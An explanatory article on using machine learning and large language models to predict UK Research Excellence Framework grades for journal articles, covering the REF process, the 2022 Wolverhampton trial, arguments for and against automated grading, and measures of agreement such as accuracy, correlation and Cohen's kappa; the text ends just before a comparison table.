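# Predicting research quality grades for journal articles with machine learning in national research assessment

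## How national exercises grade articles and what a grade predictor does

Some countries grade the research their universities produce and use the grades to distribute public money. Academics do most of this grading by reading the work, which takes a lot of time. In grade prediction, software tries to estimate the grade these readers would give a journal article, either from data about the article (how often others have cited it, where it appeared, who wrote it) or from its text. Much of the evidence comes from the UK, where *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) reports the first full-scale trial of grade prediction for a national exercise.

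The UK's exercise is the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic expert review of university research. It first ran in 2014 and again in 2021, and the next round finishes in 2029. Its main purpose is to help the government divide a block grant among universities. Much research money goes to named projects, which reviewers judge one proposal at a time, but each university decides how to spend its block grant, so the government needs another basis for setting the amount. REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025) puts the total at around £2 billion a year and lists two further purposes: accounting for public investment in research and showing the state of the country's research. The results also feed into league tables, which affect universities' standing with students.

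Thelwall and colleagues note that few countries tie funding to peer review in this way. Italy has used citation counts and journal metrics alongside its reviewers. Australia and New Zealand have recently ended comparable exercises, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector assess*.

### One article's path through REF 2021

A university whose chemists published an article on catalysts in 2018 first had to decide whether to submit it to REF 2021. Every submitted researcher needed a minimum number of outputs (pieces of research sent in for grading), and beyond that minimum the university could favour the work it thought strongest. If it chose the article, it sent it to one of 34 subject areas, called units of assessment (UoAs), in this case Chemistry. The choice of UoA may affect the grade, because an article submitted to two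 UoAs is graded separately in each, and the output rules for the next round accept that the two grades may differ (REF 2029, 2025). Universities submitted more than 185,000 outputs to REF 2021, according to REF 2029's *FAQs*, and about 82% of them were journal articles.

Each UoA has its own sub-panel of experts, which works under one of four main panels: A (medicine and life sciences), B (physical sciences, engineering and mathematics), C (social sciences) and D (arts and humanities). In total, more than a thousand experts read for about a year. They judge each output on originality, significance and rigour, which roughly mean whether it adds something new, whether it matters to other people's work, and whether its methods and reasoning hold up. The sub-panel then settles on a single grade from 0 to 4*. The table gives the level definitions, as set out for staff in Edinburgh Napier University's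 *Output Assessment Criteria* (2019), and the funding weights that Thelwall and colleagues used in their experiment.

| Panel grade | Meaning | Funding weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4* | World-leading | 100% |
| 3* | Internationally excellent, but short of the highest standards | 25% |
| 2* | Recognised internationally | 0 |
| 1* | Recognised nationally | 0 |
| 0 (unclassified) | Below the national standard, or not research as the REF defines it | 0 |

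REF 2021's *Assessment criteria and level definitions* treats "world-leading" as an absolute standard within each UoA, so panels have no quota of top grades, and in practice grades cluster near the top. REF 2021's *Overview Report by Main Panel B and Sub-panels 7 to 12* (2022) records that the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics panels judged 38% of outputs world-leading (4*), 53% internationally excellent (3*) and the remaining 9% lower. Selection presumably accounts for part of this, since universities have little reason to submit work they expect to score 2*. The clustering matters for any predictor, because giving 3* to every output in Main Panel B would have been right about half the time.

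The researchers who wrote the catalyst article never learn its grade, because only the panel and the REF team see grades for individual outputs. The REF team publishes a profile for each university in each UoA, showing the proportion of its work at each level. The panel does not explain individual grades, nobody outside learns which members read which article, and those assessed cannot contest the result. Thelwall and colleagues suppose that grades are kept secret because universities might dispute those they thought unfair, and because publication could harm researchers' privacy or mental health. The secrecy also means that no public list of graded articles exists, so only a team with the funding bodies' permission can train software on REF grades.

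### What a grade is worth, and what grading costs

Under the funding weights in the table, a 4* article earns as much as four 3* articles, and anything below 3* earns nothing. Suppose a chemistry department submits 100 articles and the panel grades 40 of them 4*, 50 of them 3* and 10 of them 2*. If a 4* article earns one unit of funding, the department earns 40 + (50 × 0.25) = 52.5 units. Lowering one article from 4* to 3* would lose the department 0.75 units, lowering one from 3* to 2* would lose it 0.25, and lowering one from 2* to 1* would lose it nothing. Each of these changes would reduce the department's average grade by the same amount.

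Thelwall and colleagues merged grades 0, 1* and 2* into one class before training because the lowest two grades were rare and the funding rule treats all three alike. This left three classes to predict instead of five. The calculation covers only outputs, but the REF also grades the wider effects of research and the environment in which people do it, and those grades also enter the overall profile.

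The University of Bristol cites an estimate that REF 2021 cost £471 million, an average of about £3 million for each university that took part, and expects REF 2029 to cost much more. REF 2021 guides the distribution of about £2 billion a year for roughly eight years, so the exercise uses roughly 3% of the money it directs. That represents a lot of academic labour, which is the main reason anyone wants a predictor. Universities do part of this work when they choose outputs and write the supporting documents, and a predictor that replaced some of the panels' reading would not reduce that part of the cost.

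### Numbers that panels could already consult

Some panels received citation counts in 2021. A tender document on Contracts Finder, the UK government's procurement site, listed 11 UoAs in which the organisers expected to supply them: the six medical and life science areas of Main Panel A, then Earth Systems and Environmental Sciences, Chemistry, Physics, Computer Science and Informatics, and Economics and Econometrics. The counts came partly from Web of Science, a database owned by Clarivate. They played a minor part, and Thelwall and colleagues describe panels using them, for example, to break ties when members disagreed. The other 23 panels had instructions to ignore citations.

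All 34 were told to ignore the journal impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. The UK's national research funder had signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which opposes judging an article by the journal it appeared in.

REF 2029 gives citation data a similar role. Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, a summary for the consultancy Research Consulting, reports that Main Panels A and B will use the data in different ways, one panel under Main Panel C will use them, and Main Panel D will not. The same rules limit AI to internal administration. So in 2029 a science panel may consult an article's citation count, but not a predicted grade based partly on that count.

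### How a grade predictor works

A predictor of the kind that Thelwall and colleagues built starts from articles whose grades are already known. The funding bodies gave the team provisional REF 2021 grades from early March 2022 for 148,977 journal articles, nearly all of those submitted. (The team's own university, Wolverhampton, was left out.)

The team then turned each article into a row of about 1,000 numbers, which serve as the predictor's inputs. Some are bibliometric indicators, which are calculated from publication records and show how often others have cited the article and how strong a record its authors have. Raw citation counts would favour older articles and fields where people cite heavily, so the team adjusted them for field and year. In the simplest version of this adjustment, an article with 30 citations scores 3 if the average for its field and year is 10. Other inputs record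 the journal's name and its citation impact. The rest come from words and short phrases in the title, abstract and keywords, such as whether "randomised controlled trial" appears there. None of the inputs measures originality, significance or rigour directly, but the team hoped that enough of them would correlate with those qualities to predict the grade.

The team then fitted a model to the rows. One of the methods that worked best was the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs (is the adjusted citation score above 2? does the article have more than ten authors?) that ends in a grade. A computer builds each tree from a different random sample of the articles, choosing the questions that best separate the 4* articles from the 3* articles and the rest. The grade with the most support among the trees becomes the predicted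 grade. The degree of support also serves as a prediction probability, the model's estimate of the chance that its grade is right. Thelwall and colleagues give examples of easy cases. A highly cited article by a large, successful team in a leading journal, using a well-regarded method, is probably 4*. An uncited article by a single new author in a little-cited journal, with no sign of a recognised method, probably belongs in the bottom class.

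A model can do very well on the articles it learned from just by fitting chance patterns in them, which is called overfitting. In Classics, the team had 227 articles and about 1,000 possible inputs, so some combination of inputs would match the grades by luck alone. To check whether a model works on other articles, researchers divide the graded articles into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. In its basic design, the team trained the model on a random half of the articles and predicted the grades of the other half, then repeated the procedure ten times with different random splits.

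An earlier attempt shows why the division is worthwhile. Statisticians at the Higher Education Funding Council for England, then the country's university funding body, analysed 149,670 outputs from REF 2014 against 17 indicators. They did not keep a separate test set, so their results probably overstate the indicators' accuracy. Even so, no indicator was correct for more than 70% of the outputs it classed as 4* in any subject.

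Thelwall and colleagues mostly trained a separate model for each UoA, because pooling subjects made the predictions worse in most cases. The amount of training data therefore varied greatly between models, with 17,929 articles in Engineering and only 227 in Classics. The predictions were best for articles that had an abstract, appeared in the citation database Scopus, and had been out long enough to gather citations. Articles from 2019 and 2020 had had little time to gather them.

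The test measures agreement with the panel, whose grade is a judgement that may be wrong. When the predicted and panel grades differ, the comparison alone cannot show which is mistaken. Thelwall and colleagues point out that if predicted grades favour some group of universities more than panel grades did, the software may have introduced a bias or removed one that the panel had.

### Trained classifiers and large language models

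The random forest is a classifier that learned from past grades how to sort articles into classes. It has no access to the written definition of 4*. If a panel had given higher grades to articles with long author lists without saying so, the classifier would learn to predict higher grades for those articles too.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade articles without any panel grades. Its developers have trained it on very large amounts of text, and the user gives it written grading criteria and the article or its abstract, then asks for a grade. It can also write a justification, which a random forest cannot, although the justification may not reflect how the LLM produced the grade. The two approaches are less distinct if someone adjusts the LLM's grades to fit a sample of panel grades, because those panel grades then serve as training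 data.

A classifier can be built only after a panel has graded a good share of the articles, and its builders need access to those confidential grades. A university doesn't have them while it is deciding what to submit, but it can run its draft selection through an LLM at any time. Some universities have started doing something like this before the panels have. In the study of 16 universities that the University of Bristol announced, researchers found that generative AI (the broader family to which LLMs belong) was widely used to prepare REF submissions and, in some places, to score the university's own research.

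### The timetable of REF 2029

REF 2029 keeps the 34 UoAs and the four main panels. It covers outputs published from 2021 through 2028, which count for 55% of the overall result. Each university submits about 2.5 outputs per full-time-equivalent researcher, but no longer has to submit a minimum number for each individual. The main panels have agreed on shared definitions of the grades for the first time. According to REF 2029 (2026), the new wording is meant to suit a wider range of disciplines and does not change the quality expected at each star level.

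Submissions close at noon on 24 November 2028. The panels grade during 2029, the REF team publishes the results that December, and the results influence funding from the academic year 2030–31. A classifier would be hard to fit into this schedule. It could not learn from the new grades until the panels had produced enough of them, some way into 2029. Training on REF 2021 grades would avoid the wait, but Thelwall and colleagues found that predictions get worse the further apart in time the training articles and the articles to be graded were published. Articles from 2027 and 2028 would also have few citations when they reached the panels, as those from 2019 and 2020 did in the last round.

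## Three views on who, or what, should grade

REF 2029 leaves grading to human panels, but people disagree about whether later rounds should. Some would let a formula or a model assign grades, at least in some subjects. Others would give panels a predicted grade only as advice. A third group wants people to grade unaided, either on principle or until a trustworthy tool exists. Several of the writers below combine parts of these views.

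### Letting a formula or a model assign grades

Arguments for grading without panels predate today's AI. In *The Research Excellence Framework is lumbering and expensive*, Dunleavy (2011) dismissed the panels' work as a bogus form of peer review and proposed a digital census of academic research at a fraction of the cost. In 2013 the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop argued that a psychology department's h-index was a good predictor of the funding it won through the 2008 exercise. (An h-index of 40 means 40 of the department's papers have at least 40 citations each.) According to Times Higher Education's *Can the research excellence framework run on metrics?*, a team of physicists later found that the index did not predict REF results, which cast doubt on extending the idea to other disciplines.

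In *Running the REF on a rainy Sunday afternoon*, Harzing (2017), a professor of international management at Middlesex University, argued for ranking universities by citations. Harzing used free software to count citations to work that 118 universities published between 2008 and 2013, then ranked the universities by their totals. The ranking correlated at 0.97 with one that combined REF 2014 results with staff numbers. The method doesn't grade individual articles, and universities wouldn't have to choose which work to submit.

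Harzing argues that because the government funds universities, not individual articles or researchers, it needs a fair total for each university, not a correct grade for each article. Citation counts are often misleading for a single article, but she expects many of the errors to cancel out across thousands. She also thinks critics compare a crude version of metrics with an idealised version of peer review. In practice, Harzing (2018) writes in a conference paper of the same title, the reviewers are "hurried semi-experts" who may be influenced by the journal's name, the author's university or the author's demographic characteristics. Some had to read more than 1,000 articles, often outside their own area, and then destroy their notes, whereas anyone with a computer can repeat a citation ranking and check it.

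Harzing would exempt the performing arts, which often produce no publications, and some of the humanities, where scholars may cite a work in order to attack it. She would have academics spend the time saved on reading junior colleagues' drafts and funding applications. She also quotes the sociologist Derek Sayer, who wrote in 2015 that there was a compelling reason to use metrics, "not because it is necessarily a valid measure of anything" but because they were as reliable as the panels and much cheaper. On this argument, metrics are worth using even if citations measure quality poorly, provided that panel grades are no better.

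In *Peer review and citation data in predicting university rankings, a large-scale analysis*, Pride and Knoth (2018) analysed 191,000 papers from 154 institutions. They concluded that citation data and peer review agree closely enough at the institutional level for citations to replace some of the panels' reviewing. This was their answer to the standard objection that the two agree poorly for individual articles.

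Other proposals cover only some subjects. In *The case for rethinking peer review in REF*, written around 2024, Morgan-Thomas and Dudau found that REF 2021 results in business and management closely followed a ranking of journals, although panels had been told to ignore where work was published. They ask what reading the work adds if the grades repeat the journal ranking. They would cut back peer review in business, management and economics and put the effort into interdisciplinary research and new fields. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Sir Adrian Smith, then president of the Royal Society, told a House of Lords committee in September 2025 that a statistical model had reproduced the national exercise's results for physics and chemistry in five minutes in an experiment some 20 years earlier. He proposed no replacement, but said he did not believe the REF was the best use of human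 brain power.

Thelwall and colleagues devised three ways for a model to assign some of the grades within the existing exercise. In the simplest, panels in the most predictable subjects would read all the recent articles and half of the older ones, and the model would grade the rest. A more cautious scheme would keep only a subset of predictions expected to be at least 85% accurate and return the other articles to the panel. The third scheme uses active learning: the panel would read a tenth of the articles, then repeatedly read those with the least certain predictions until the remaining predictions were accurate enough. The team recommended none of the three, although all would save some time and apply the same rules to every university in a subject.

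Nearly all these writers cite cost, but it is a much stronger argument for a citation ranking than for partial automation. Thelwall and colleagues guessed that 1,000 panel members each spend a quarter of a year on outputs, or 250 person-years in total, which would cost £20 million at their figure of £80,000 a year. They call this a wild estimate, and Harzing puts the time at over 1,000 person-years. At £20 million, the panels' reading would account for only about 4% of the estimated £471 million cost of REF 2021. A model that graded a tenth of the journal articles would then save about £1.6 million, minus the cost of building and running it. A citation ranking could save far more, because universities would no longer need to choose and review outputs before submitting them. Harzing accepts that assessing the wider effects of research might still need a separate exercise, which would reduce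 the saving.

### Expecting automation without advocating it

Some people who discuss an automated REF are making a forecast. In *Pause for REFlection* (September 2025), a study funded by Research England, England's research funding body, Watermeyer, Crick and Phipps drew on their consultations with research leaders and REF staff. They reported a broad consensus that AI would inevitably play a larger part in the REF, and that the exercise might have to become entirely automated to survive. They also relayed strong warnings about bias, inaccuracy and manipulation, such as white text on a white page, which a human reader cannot see but an LLM will read. They themselves recommended a common guidebook and said universities should keep control of the decision instead of handing it to technology companies.

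In an essay discussed below, however, the librarian Caroline Ball cites Watermeyer and Phipps as calling the use of generative AI for the REF a "no-brainer" because of the work and money it could save. That is a reason to use AI somewhere in the exercise, but not a sufficient reason to let it set the grades.

Gadd and Parsons, in *Before we automate REF there are three issues we need to talk about*, object that the study's final report describes what is inevitable without settling what is desirable. They also question how representative the consensus is. Half of the interviewees came from the Russell Group, an association of large research universities that makes up about 15% of the institutions submitting to the REF, and the report found that experiments with AI were concentrated in well-resourced universities.

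Salmon (2026), in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*, reports that Watermeyer and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute told a conference that the REF 2029 ban on AI judgements would become harder to sustain. They may well be right, but a rule that is hard to enforce can still be worth having. Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman (2026), in *Can national research assessment systems survive the AI storm?*, also expect AI to reshape national assessment, and describe this as a threat that some countries' systems can withstand better than others.

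### Giving panels a predicted grade as advice

The Leiden Manifesto (2015), a set of ten principles for research metrics, says that numbers should support expert judgement and not replace it. The Metric Tide (2015), a review of metrics in UK research assessment, takes the same position. The fourth option that Thelwall and colleagues considered applies this idea to predicted grades.

Under this option, if two members of the Chemistry panel could not agree whether an article was 3* or 4*, they could look up its predicted grade and the prediction probability, as some panels already do with citation counts. A panel could also use predictions to replace a third reviewer or to check its finished grades for anomalies. For an article on the economics of vaccination, the Economics and Econometrics panel could see a prediction from the Public Health model alongside one from its own. Each panel would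 decide which of these uses to adopt, if any.

The panel would not see the predictions until it had reliably graded at least half of its articles and was dealing with the difficult cases at the end. The model must be trained on those grades, and the delay also stops reviewers from relying on the predictions too early. If the software failed, the panel could continue without it. The team did not expect this option to save time, but expected it to make grades more accurate because a predicted grade uses more information than a citation count.

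Most of the panel members in the team's focus groups preferred some version of this option. Two favoured active learning and one wanted no AI at all. However, a panel chair objected that delaying borderline decisions until the predictions arrived would create a lot of extra work, and others thought the administrative work would outweigh the benefit.

Thelwall and colleagues judged this the best option if universities and funders wanted to use predictions in grading, but advised against it. They thought the benefits were small and that including journal data and other inputs that researchers could manipulate would be unhealthy for academia. They recommended that the next REF use predictions only in a pilot, with no effect on grades.

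Others have since made the case for advice with LLMs in mind. Gadd and Jennings (2025), in *Is there a place for AI in research assessment?*, compare AI to metrics: assessors often do better when they consult suitable indicators, so long as their own judgement takes priority. They would let AI summarise a submission, point out inconsistencies or offer a view of its content, but would not hand it the decision. (Gadd is the co-author of the reply to the Bristol-led study.)

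One of the three essays in Times Higher Education's *Could generative AI improve the REF?* (2025) favours building a shared system. In it, Caroline Clewley, who advises Imperial College London on AI in education, and Lee Clewley, who leads AI work at a drug discovery company, argue that a ban would lead people to use AI secretly, and that rich universities would develop good methods while poorer ones fell behind. They propose a single audited platform on which AI agents with access to journals and citation databases gather material, look for patterns and check the process. Experts would still judge originality, significance and rigour. Universities could test their submissions on the platform in advance. The Clewleys do not say what such a test would report, but it would be of limited use to a university unless it gave some hint of the likely grade.

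Earney makes a related argument in *Generative AI and the REF* (December 2025), written for Jisc, the UK universities' shared technology body, where he is a managing director. He thinks AI could make assessment more consistent and less burdensome. He wants each university to publish a policy and disclose its use of AI, and he wants shared infrastructure so that the benefits do not depend on a university's wealth. He also asks for guidance for panels, but does not propose that they use predicted grades.

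Ben Steyn, co-head of the UK Metascience Unit, a public body that studies how research works, would instead give assessors a set of separately tested AI indicators, beginning with novelty and moving on to rigour and impact. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) describes his plan, which leaves value judgements about quality to people. A panel member can do little with a bare prediction of 4* except accept or ignore it, but a novelty score is easier to dispute because a reviewer may know of an earlier paper with the same result.

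### Keeping grading with people

James Loxley, a professor of early modern literature at Edinburgh, objects in principle to grading with AI in another of the Times Higher Education essays. He does not want universities to refuse AI altogether, and he thinks some tools may help with research and teaching. He concedes that nobody likes the REF, but writes that panel members try to bring care and rigour to grading precisely because it is so difficult, and that the work relies on judgement only people can exercise. In his view, handing over any of it would place far too much trust in a technology that does not think. He attributes the blandness and errors of AI writing to how LLMs work, not to their present stage of development, so a better test score would not answer his objection.

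Gadd and Jennings accept AI as an aid but give another reason of principle against relying on it alone. They ask whether any researcher would be happy to know that only automation had assessed their work. In their account, assessment by colleagues checks results, but researchers also learn from it that someone in their field has seen and values their work, and assessors learn from doing it. Even a perfectly accurate model would provide neither benefit. This argument is less persuasive for the REF than for journal review or promotion because REF panels never tell researchers what they thought of an article, although researchers would still know that colleagues had read it.

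Some of the panel members Thelwall and colleagues consulted also objected on principle. One comment was that scoring an article without analysing its content went against the spirit of research evaluation. Another was that human expertise was central to the REF's purpose. Panel members also valued the REF's ability to recognise excellent work in unexpected places, and feared that a model trained on citations, journals and author teams would reinforce existing hierarchies.

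The argument from tacit knowledge, which experts gain from experience and don't write down, can be an objection in principle to machine grading or a comment on current tools. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of an engineering experiment on bricks that used a type of oven known to be unsuitable for bricks containing traces of organic matter. An expert might notice this, but no AI in 2022 would have, even with the full text of every relevant article. The team thought this limit might lessen over time. They thought a system would need the full texts of most scholarly articles and millions of peer review reports to judge originality and rigour, and that this might become practical within a decade.

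In the remaining essay, Ball, an academic librarian at the University of Derby, objects to using generative AI in the REF unless eight conditions are met, covering both universities' preparations and the evaluation itself. For example, universities would need purpose-built models that correct for known biases, allow for differences between disciplines, and don't mark down new topics for having few precedents. She thinks meeting the conditions is possible in theory but nearly impossible for REF 2029, and would probably cost more than it saved. The Wolverhampton predictor could not meet her condition that the software disregard metrics, publication venue and the author's position, because it relied on citations and journal data.

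Funders also have practical reasons to wait. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reports that Catriona Firth of Research England opposes experimenting within the REF because so much money is at stake. Her objection does not rule out testing outside the exercise, and some of the panel members who preferred advisory predictions also wanted a parallel trial.

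### Where the views part

The accuracy a predictor needs depends on its use. Thelwall and colleagues set 85% agreement with the panel as their minimum for letting a model assign grades. Focus group members thought this too low, and one panel's representative suggested 90% or even 95%. A model used to break ties might only need to do better than a citation count. *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation* (2025) adds that the most accurate method overall may still be unacceptable if it is substantially biased against a group such as women or applied researchers.

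The panel's grade is also a disputed standard. Harzing calls the agreement between peer reviewers notoriously low, and Gadd and Jennings ask whether a mismatch between AI and human scores reveals more about the AI or the humans. If a second panel would disagree with the first as often as a model does, the model may be no worse than the second panel. Defenders of the panels answer that panel members had extensive training against bias in 2021.

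Much of the disagreement about averaging comes from people looking at different levels of aggregation. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, note that *The Metric Tide* found low agreement between metrics and reviewers, while earlier studies found much more. *The Metric Tide* gave priority to individual outputs, which Harzing considers a mistake. Thelwall told *Nature* (2022) that predicted and human scores correlated very highly once averaged, but his team considered the resulting changes for some universities much too large to accept.

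A high correlation between totals may be weak evidence about quality. Kernohan, writing for the higher education site Wonkhe in December 2022, repeats Gadd's observation that sharing out the money by staff numbers alone would give fundamentally the same results. Big universities have more staff, more citations and more REF funding. This makes the expense of the REF harder to justify, but it also weakens the evidence from Harzing's correlation of 0.97, because both of her rankings depend on size.

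Kernohan also notes that a grade predictor predicts the assessment a person would give, rather than assessing the research itself. Someone who only wants to divide a budget may not mind how the software makes its predictions. The method matters more to someone who expects universities to pursue whatever raises the predicted grades, or who thinks an article deserves 4* only for its originality, significance and rigour.

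LLMs change this argument because they can read the article and the criteria. Most arguments for formulas, and the whole Wolverhampton trial, came before anyone could use LLMs to grade on a large scale. In December 2026, Salmon wrote of "the rapidly improving ability of frontier models to evaluate research well" and reported Firth's view that the obstacle could well be how policymakers and researchers perceive the use of AI. Steyn still warns that giving an LLM a paper without detailed instructions risks abdicating responsibility for the result.

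The Bristol-led study recommended an apparent compromise, in which people verify that final judgements rest on academic expertise. Gadd and Parsons doubt that this human sign-off would keep working, because reviewers develop their expertise partly by reading closely. If AI takes over the reading, there may be too few people by the 2030s or 2040s who can tell when its grade is wrong.

Even a tool that passed every test would need someone with the authority to adopt it. Watermeyer and colleagues want universities to make that decision, but Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) reports that their staff largely oppose using AI in the assessment. Steyn says his unit produces evidence and does not set policy. One project it supports, involving philosophers of science, will examine who should decide how much each AI indicator counts, and whether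 automated assessment is harder to justify in the arts and humanities.

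## How to measure agreement between predicted and human grades

Harzing reported a correlation of 0.97, while the Wolverhampton team asked for 85% accuracy. The two figures measure different things, and the same predictions can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a panel has graded 100 articles from one university and a model has predicted a grade for each. (The numbers are invented.)

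| Panel grade | Predicted 4* | Predicted 3* | Predicted 2* or lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4* | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 3* | 12 | 26 | 2 | 40 |
| 2* or lower | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 53 | 41 | 6 | 100 |

### Accuracy and the baseline

The model and the panel agree on 40 + 26 + 4 = 70 articles, so accuracy is 70%. Whether that is good depends on how easy the grades were to guess. Half of the articles are 4*, so someone who had read none of them could write 4* on all 100 and be right 50 times. That 50% is the baseline. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, a condensed account of the REF 2021 trial, therefore report accuracy above the baseline:

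accuracy above the baseline = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In the example this is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, or 40%. Grading every article 4* produces 50 errors and the model makes 30, so the model removes 40% of the errors. The figure is easy to misread as percentage points. The team's best result, 42% above the baseline, was an accuracy of 72%, only about 20 percentage points higher than the baseline.

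Neither measure accounts for the size of an error. The model gave 4* to one article that the panel put in the bottom class, and this lowers accuracy no more than giving 3* to a 4* article. One remedy is to count predictions within one grade of the human grade, as *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) does for essay marks. This is almost useless with only three grades, because giving every article the middle grade, 3*, would put all 100 predictions within one grade, compared with 99 for the model.

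### Correlation

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If x is an article's panel grade, y its predicted grade, and x̄ and ȳ the averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

With the grades coded as 4, 3 and 2, Pearson's correlation (r) is 0.60 in the example. It treats the step from 4* to 3* as equal to the step from 3* to 2*, although the first is worth three times the second under the funding rule. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the grades. It applies the same formula to the articles' ranks, with tied articles sharing an average rank, and is 0.58 in the example.

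A high correlation doesn't show that the grades are equal. If a grader is always one grade too low, giving 3* to every 4* article, 2* to every 3* article and so on, both correlations are 1 even though every grade is wrong. The formula subtracts each grader's average before comparing their grades, so a constant gap doesn't affect the correlation. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the same warning about a heart monitor that always reads ten beats too high.

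### Cohen's kappa

Kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.70, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the model assigned its grades at random in the same proportions. The panel gave 4* to 50% of the articles and the model gave it to 53%, so they would agree on 4* by chance for 0.50 × 0.53 = 26.5% of articles. Adding the chance agreement on 3* (0.40 × 0.41) and on the bottom class (0.10 × 0.06) brings pₑ to 0.435. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.435) / (1 − 0.435), or about 0.47. This is the same formula as for accuracy above the baseline, with chance agreement in place of the baseline.

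Kappa can change a lot when some grades are much more common than others. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog could be used for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, yet kappa was only 0.18. Because the vets passed nearly every eye, chance alone would have produced 86% agreement, which left little room for agreement above chance. When the researchers altered the data so that about half of the eyes passed, with the same number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

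The low kappa did reflect some disagreement, since both vets failed only one of the eight eyes that at least one of them failed. But a model may have a lower kappa in one UoA than in another just because the first UoA's panel gave most articles the same grade. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, conclude that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms.

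Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good kappa. *Do they agree?* (Baccini and De Nicolao, 2015) lists five published scales. The example's kappa of 0.47 is "moderate" on two, "fair to good" on one and "unacceptable" on the other two.

They collected the scales because of a dispute in Italy. In the national exercise for 2004–2010, the evaluation agency graded some articles with a formula based on citations and journal impact, and sent others to reviewers. To justify mixing the methods, it applied both to a sample of 9,199 articles. It reported an overall kappa of 0.32 or 0.38, depending on the weights (explained below), and called the agreement "more than adequate". Baccini and De Nicolao called it poor in most fields. Their judgment is better supported, since none of the five scales rates 0.32 or 0.38 as good. With thousands of articles, even slight agreement is statistically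 different from zero, so that result, which the agency's side also cited, does not show that the agreement was adequate.

The Italian figure also depends on which articles are counted. The formula gave no grade when the evidence from an article's citations conflicted with the evidence from its journal, and the agency dropped about 1,600 such articles before calculating kappa. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao later obtained the raw data and, using the agency's own weights, found a kappa of 0.34 without the dropped articles and 0.23 with those articles counted as disagreements (*On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, 2018). The lower figure seems too harsh, because reviewers graded such articles anyway in the real exercise. A similar choice arises with a predictor that returns uncertain articles to the panel, since high accuracy on the articles it keeps is of little use if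 it keeps very few.

### Weighted kappa

Weighted kappa makes large errors count for more. Each pair of grades gets a penalty w, and the formula compares the penalties that occurred with those expected by chance:

κw = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

O is the number of articles in each cell of the table, and E is the number expected there by chance. In quadratic weighted kappa, w is the squared distance between the two grades divided by the square of the largest possible distance. With three grades, w is 0.25 for an error of one grade and 1 for an error of two. The example has 29 errors of one grade and one error of two, so the weighted errors sum to 8.25. The sum expected by chance is 20.35, so weighted kappa is 1 − 8.25 / 20.35, or about 0.59.

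*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) describes this as the standard measure for automated essay scoring, but cautions that the quadratic penalty may not match the meaning of the marking scheme. With linear weights, which penalize an error of two grades only twice as much as an error of one, the example's figure falls to 0.52. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* cites a comparison on 20 published tables, in which quadratic weights gave a higher value than linear weights 19 times.

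Baccini and colleagues call the choice of weights completely subjective. The Italian agency based one set on the points that each grade earned, so some two-grade errors counted more than others. This is reasonable if the aim is to distribute money, though the agency's critics found it counter-intuitive. Weighting each error by the difference in REF funding between the two grades (0.75 between 4* and 3*, 0.25 between 3* and 2*) gives a kappa of 0.53 for the example.

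Quadratic weights can also hide a lot of error. The grader who is always one grade too low gets a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.47 without a single correct grade. Matthijs Warrens, a methodologist at Leiden University, proved that if the number of grades is odd and one grader's grades are distributed symmetrically around the middle grade, the articles that both graders put in the middle have no effect on the result. For example, two graders might agree on half of 40 articles, with no shared middle grades, and have a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.67. Adding 160 articles that both give the middle grade, 3*, can raise agreement to 90% while kappa stays at 0.67. REF panels give far more 4* than 2* grades, so the condition won't hold exactly, but a model's success on 3* articles may still count for less than a reader would expect.

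### Merging the lowest grades

Merging the grades below 3*, as Thelwall and colleagues did, makes exact agreement easier. Predictions that matched on the full scale still match, and a 2* prediction for a 1* article becomes correct. The gain in accuracy is probably small in the REF, where few articles fall below 2*. The errors that merging removes do not affect funding, but they would matter to anyone who wanted to tell weak articles from very weak ones.

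Merging grades also raises chance agreement, so kappa may not improve. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) gives the general result. In the example, merging 3* with the bottom class raises accuracy from 70% to 77% and kappa from 0.47 to 0.54. Merging 4* with 3* instead raises accuracy to 92%, but 90% of the articles are then in the larger class. Accuracy above the baseline falls from 40% to 20%, and kappa falls from 0.47 to 0.46.

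### Errors in money

Under the REF funding weights, with a 4* article worth one unit, the panel's grades are worth 50 + (40 × 0.25) = 60 units. The predicted grades are worth 53 + (41 × 0.25) = 63.25 units. The university gains 3.25 units, a funding error of 5.4%, although 30 grades are wrong. Most of the errors cancelled out, because grades that were too high added 11.25 units while grades that were too low removed 8.

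A small error in money is therefore weak evidence that the grades are right. The table compares the model with three graders whom nobody would want to employ. One writes 4* on everything, one is always a grade too low, and one shuffles the panel's own grades at random among the articles. (The figures assume that the ten lowest articles are all 2*, and those for the shuffler are averages.)

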